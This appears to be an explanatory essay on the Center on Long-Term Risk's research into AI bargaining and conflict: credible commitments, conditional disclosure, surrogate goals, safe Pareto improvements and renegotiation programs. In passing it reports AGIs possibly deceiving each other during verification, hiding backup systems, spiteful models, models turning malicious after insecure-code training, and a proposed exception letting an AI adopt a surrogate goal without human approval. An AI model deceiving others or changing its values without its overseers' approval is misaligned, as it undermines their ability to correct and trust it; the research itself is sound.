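In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level, would avoid wars that harm everyone involved. The case for optimism is that AGIs may be much better than people at making commitments and at revealing private information in a way others can check. They could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

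Disclosure could prevent the war in which A has a secret weapon. A may be afraid to reveal the weapon because B could learn how to counter it, but A could reveal it on condition that B commits not to use the information. They could then hold a lottery for the prize that gives A a 95% chance of winning, the same chance A would have in a war. A would expect 95 from the lottery and B would expect 5, compared with 75 and −15 from a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton developed a framework for such conditional disclosures in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. The 2022 sequence draws on their work for the claim that agents able to make these disclosures and the matching commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning that no other outcome would be better for all of them.

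A reader asked how an agent inspecting a copy would know that the copy was genuine. One of the authors agreed that the question was important and knew of no work on open-source game theory that really explained how an agent could get enough evidence. The authors had assumed that AGIs might solve such practical problems in ways people cannot foresee, but AGIs might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

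Another participant suggested giving access to the code and weights on the devices the AGI was communicating from. But those devices could be running a modified copy while the original remained elsewhere. A digital signature would not rule this out if the AGI controlled the key, since it could then sign anything. A third party could hold the key or run the server, but then both sides would again have to trust an outsider.

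Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post in the sequence, gives three reasons why capable systems might still fail to use commitment and disclosure. Designing a more transparent successor could take time and resources, and an AGI that stopped to do it might fall dangerously behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they could build such successors. And some facts about a very complex agent, such as how willing it is to fight, may be impossible to summarise or verify without resource-intensive simulations.

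Even with perfect credibility, parties can still make incompatible commitments. Clifton calls this miscoordination and adds it to Fearon's explanations of war. Fearon assumed that the parties would settle on an efficient equilibrium if one existed, but rational agents can have mistaken beliefs about each other. In the game of chicken above, if each side thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will commit, committing has an expected payoff of 6.2, compared with 4.7 for holding back. Both therefore commit, and both get −10.

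Clifton suggests that agents could prepare for clashes between their commitments by making conditional commitments in layers. If the first commitments clash, the agents try a second bargaining process, and so on. This could reduce the risk, although a clash might also occur at the next level.

Partial progress towards credible commitments could make conflict worse. Clifton warns that more credible commitments might embolden agents to make threats, and says that some of CLR's internal modelling supports this, without giving the details. The threat game shows how this could happen. If threats are not credible, Threatener makes none. If a commitment device makes them credible but one target in five still refuses, Threatener's expected payoff from making a threat is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, so it makes one. One threat in five then ends in punishment, whereas there was no punishment before.

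### What conflict research could add to alignment research

These problems might matter little if ordinary alignment research would solve them. In the introduction to the sequence, the Center on Long-Term Risk researchers focus on intent alignment, which means that AI systems try to do what their overseers want. They ask when technical work on conflict would prevent wars that no overseer would endorse after careful reflection. For this work to make a difference, AGIs must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict by default. Also, either intent alignment must not be enough to prevent such conflict, or it must be possible to reduce the risk even when AGIs are not intent-aligned.

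An aligned AI system could still make a bad commitment because it, or its overseers, had not thought enough about bargaining. It would normally have good reason to consult its overseers before doing anything irreversible, but a catastrophe might leave them unable to answer. The system could also unintentionally corrupt their preferences, so that consulting them no longer helped. Research on bargaining could identify commitments that aligned systems should avoid or postpone.

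If alignment fails, it may be too late to teach an AI system subtle bargaining strategies, but cruder changes to its training might still prevent spite. If developers select whichever system does best relative to its rivals, a system can benefit from harming the others. Rewarding each system for its own performance would remove that incentive. Developers could do this without knowing exactly which goals the systems were acquiring, but they would have to act before the systems began behaving well just to get through training.

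Another option is to leave the whole problem to aligned AI assistants, which might do the research much faster than people. The researchers accept this as a reason to postpone questions that can wait, but it is less persuasive for commitments that people or early AI systems might lock in before the assistants have done the work.

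## What did the Center on Long-Term Risk do with the problem after 2020?

In her post, Leskelä promised further work on the consequences of commitment ability, on minds made of separate modules, and on cooperation between agents that can communicate only a little. None of it seems to have appeared under her name. Her colleagues took up the consequences of commitment ability, most fully in the 2022 sequence on conflict between AGIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026, but none after her post clearly matches the other two topics.

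In late 2022 Leskelä was still at CLR, one of six researchers in the group Clifton led on the causes of conflict. Most of that group's research from 2022 stayed internal, so she may have contributed to unpublished work. She did not co-author any of the papers discussed below.

Leskelä asked how AI systems could make their commitments believable. In those papers, her colleagues mostly assumed that AI systems could do this, and asked what would still go wrong.

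### Agents that disagree about what is fair

Two companies might each train an AI system to negotiate for them, with no contact between the developers before the systems meet. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argued that the usual methods for training cooperative agents would often fail here. Researchers had mostly tried those methods on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues used a game with several. Two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky, and get nothing if their choices differ:

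| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides for both | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Someone who wants the highest total will choose Bach, and someone who cares most about the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky. The coin is the Nash solution because it has the highest product. If the payoffs were symmetric (3 and 2 for Bach, 2 and 3 for Stravinsky), the coin would be the choice under every impartial standard.

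Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated version of this game, and on a more complex one in which two agents collect coins on a grid. Some agents used LOLA, a method in which each learner takes account of how the other is learning. Others used a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent learns to maximise fairness by a particular standard and to punish partners who deviate from it.

LOLA agents from separate training runs cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky both often got less than they could have. Neither player can gain from a mismatch in that game, so temptation to cheat doesn't explain the result. Tit-for-tat can also fail when agents are trained towards different goals. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff may mistake a partner trained to equalise payoffs for a cheat, and punish it.

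As a remedy, they tested letting agents accept more than one standard and look for one that both accept. This significantly increased cooperation, but flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Player 2 will accept either the highest total or equality, Player 1 can get 4 instead of 2 by refusing everything except the highest total. If Player 2 is just as stubborn about equality, both get nothing, so deciding how flexible to be is another game of chicken.

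The players in these experiments knew each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton dropped that assumption in their work on conditional disclosure, the source of the earlier secret weapon example. In their model, each player has private information and submits a program that determines what the player reveals and does.

Their main theorem is a folk theorem, a type of result showing that many outcomes can be equilibria. Roughly, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player expects to get at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it without knowing its secret. These outcomes include efficient ones. The theorem assumes that programs are readable and binding, that players can prove what they disclose, and that they start with the same beliefs about what the secrets might be. Because many equilibria are possible, the players could still disagree about which is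 fair.

### Surrogate goals

CLR's other approach was to reduce the harm done when negotiations fail. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post.

An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something that would otherwise not matter to it, such as nobody pressing a certain harmless button. The hope is that anyone who wants to extort the agent will threaten to press the button.

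In the earlier threat game, where one target in five refused to give in, Threatener expected to gain 3.6 and Target expected to lose 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. If Target fears the button just as much as the original threat, and Threatener loses only 1 by pressing it, Threatener prefers to threaten the button because it then expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. Pressing the button harms nothing Target originally valued, so by those original values Target's expected loss falls to 0.8 × 5 = 4. Both are better off, although Threatener extorts as often as before.

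The arrangement depends on Target giving in to threats against the button as often as it would to the original threat. If it gave in less often, Threatener might go back to the original. If it gave in more often, it would attract more threats. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), calls this property concession equivalence and points out that an agent could have it without any broad change to its preferences, because it would only need a reliable policy for responding to this kind of threat. If Threatener doubts the policy, Target can compensate it by responding equally to button threats that are much easier to carry out.

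### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They imagine people who delegate a game to representatives and cannot predict how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the representatives' instructions that cannot leave anyone worse off, however the representatives would have played.

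A recent example comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. It is a game of chicken with one unusual feature. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player always does better by swerving, so it never concedes. But the two players can commit in advance to a different version of the game:

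| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new version, "dare" and "swerve" are only words that the players write down. Their commitments then determine what they do. For example, if only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first gives it 3 out of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery worth −2 to each, with a 5 in 12 chance that both really dare and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

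Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves each player's preferences between risks, so each has the same reasons to dare or swerve. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off. They also don't need to agree on who would have won. Two players who both expected to get 5 would refuse to toss a coin for the winning position, because the toss is worth only 3 to each on average, but both could accept the new game.

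Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that players can sometimes create an SPI by committing to destroy some of their own payoff, or by selling an outsider a contract on the result. With outside buyers, SPIs exist in essentially every game except those in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In randomly generated games, the new methods produced larger SPIs than earlier methods, and produced them more often. Payments between players helped especially.

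In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer apply the theory to an outsider who must decide which of two games other people will play.

### When demands of 50% and 80% clash

An SPI makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but each agent still needs a reason to adopt it. There may also be many SPIs to choose from, and agents that insist on different ones still have the coordination problem they started with. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé addressed both problems with renegotiation programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024).

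In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI system. Each submits a program to a central server, and each will attempt a takeover if they cannot agree. A's program demands a 50% share whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B's program triggers the device.

With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But if each finds that the other is also using a renegotiation program, both respond to the clash in demands by proposing to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because their proposals match, they do this. The conflict is still serious, but both prefer it to a conflict with doomsday devices. If only one has a renegotiation program, it behaves exactly as it would have without one.

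A's program offers the milder conflict only if B demands no more than it would have demanded from A's original program. If B raises its demand to 90% because A is willing to renegotiate, it loses the offer. Without this condition, B might demand more because a refusal is now less dangerous.

But A could have the same temptation earlier, when it chooses its original demand. An agent that expects a mild conflict may ask for more, just as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni describes two possible safeguards. Under participation independence, A demands the same as if B had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, A demands the same as if it had known beforehand that B would not take part. Suppose A demands 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known B would stay out. A then meets the first condition but not the second. It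 is still unclear which safeguard B should insist on.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, players prefer to be willing to renegotiate at least to a minimum payoff for each player. That minimum is the lowest payoff the player could get in any efficient outcome. When two sides divide a prize worth 100, each side's minimum is 0, which it gets if the other side takes everything.

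Suppose a war at even odds would do 80 units of damage to each side, so each expects 50 − 80 = −30. Renegotiation then guarantees both at least 0. But in the first war example, the damage was 20 and each side expected 30, which was already above the minimum, so the theorem guarantees them no improvement. The researchers also proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this minimum. The result therefore applies mainly to conflicts so destructive that both sides would rather surrender, and it could leave the outcomes of many ordinary wars unchanged. The guarantee is still useful given CLR's concern with the worst outcomes.

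The minimum is so low because a more generous fallback from A, such as one worth 20, would leave B with less to lose by demanding the whole prize. B has no such incentive when the fallback gives it no more than surrender would.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden has since found a flaw in the construction. One of the paper's algorithms offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni agrees that the algorithm needs reworking and thinks a conditional offer would probably solve the problem, but had not formally confirmed this when the agenda came out.

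### What the results assume about verification

These results assume much of what Leskelä doubted. In renegotiation, A's program has to predict what B would have demanded from a program B never faced in order to decide whether B deserves the milder conflict, whereas CliqueBot only has to compare two texts. Leskelä thought predictions of this kind might be infeasible. The central server in the example also acts as a trusted outsider, which the parties may not have.

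DiGiovanni lists precise verification among the assumptions CLR would like to relax. One possibility is for an AI system to adopt a surrogate goal and delegate all its bargaining to a successor with this goal. Others might then only have to verify that the goal had changed. This would be simpler, but they would still have to find a goal in what is probably a large neural network and be sure that the agent had not kept another system in reserve.

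DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) mentions interpretability tools and fine-tuning as ways AI systems might make commitments verifiable. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that nobody has private information and that only two agents interact at a time. DiGiovanni doesn't expect the first two assumptions to change which interventions look most promising. Even if that is right, it leaves open whether two systems from different developers could check each other at all, and what resources that would take. Leskelä's questions about disguise, unequal abilities and expensive arbitrators also remain open.

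DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that even better verification would not be enough to prevent clashes. Suppose Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. Alice has a reason to make her program demand more if he looks, because someone who looks is probably planning to adapt to what he finds. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and risk a conflict. A program that backs down whenever their demands clash would not help him either, for the same reason that revocable demands would not.

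### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without CLR's help. The agenda is about the chance that earlier AI systems or their developers will make this impossible by mistake.

For instance, developers might sensibly guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans, and expects it to add very little risk. Developers may want more evidence of that, since the system would have to judge whether the exception applied.

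Mistakes could also remove other parties' reasons to cooperate. A surrogate goal may only work if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that threats will later target a surrogate goal instead, has less reason to keep those demands modest. Others might then refuse to threaten the surrogate goal.

CLR's plan has three parts:

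- **Testing current models.** CLR wants to find clear cases in which models recommend irreversible commitments too hastily, misunderstand SPIs or fail to look into them before a high-stakes decision. The tests would start with conversations and move on to simulated negotiations between AI agents. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may be rare and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones.
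- **Theory and advice for AI companies.** Researchers would work out when agents have an individual reason to accept SPIs and how developers might accidentally rule them out. They would then recommend inexpensive precautions to the companies' technical staff.
- **Preparing to automate the research.** CLR is developing a benchmark to show which parts of SPI research it can safely delegate to AI systems. In April 2026, DiGiovanni found current models "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even with a lot of context.

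The agenda focuses on narrow failures of reasoning partly because broader attempts to change how models bargain could backfire. This caution seems right, since a model that became more willing to compromise in general might be easier to exploit. A model that thinks before making an irreversible commitment keeps most of its options.

### CLR and the wider field

CLR also helped build a field around these questions. According to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, a grantmaker called the Center for Emerging Risk Research committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, partly on CLR's advice, and three CLR staff formed the team that set it up. The same grantmaker gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory under Conitzer, which Oesterheld joined. Sauerberg was a visiting scholar there and a summer fellow at CLR, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's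 *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026). Much of the recent mathematics of SPIs therefore comes from people who have ties to CLR but work elsewhere.

In 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Lewis Hammond, another former CLR fellow, and many colleagues, including Clifton. Hammond and colleagues list commitment problems as one of seven factors that could lead groups of AI systems to miscoordinate, fight or collude. They discuss the agreements that agents miss when they cannot commit, and the extortion and mistakes caused by rigidity that commitment makes possible. Both concerns were in Clifton's agenda five years earlier, but the report presents them to readers with no particular interest in s-risks.

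CLR gradually moved towards experiments with language models. In 2022 Clifton's group began building a dataset to test how models reason about cooperation, along with methods for generating such tests automatically. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director, and Taylor left that August, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. Cook stayed on, with Niels Warncke leading the empirical research.

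CLR now divides most of its research between SPIs and AI "personas", the bundles of related traits that language models can acquire in training. CLR researchers helped discover that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. They also helped develop inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to show an unwanted trait during training so that it shows less of that trait afterwards.

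This work is further from Leskelä's question, but it is connected to conflict because the traits that worry CLR include spitefulness, sadism and a desire to punish. In 2025 its researchers investigated whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings, but they had not published the results by the end of that year. SPIs rely on each side wanting to avoid the worst outcomes for itself, but a sufficiently spiteful AI system might reject an SPI because it would also help its rival.
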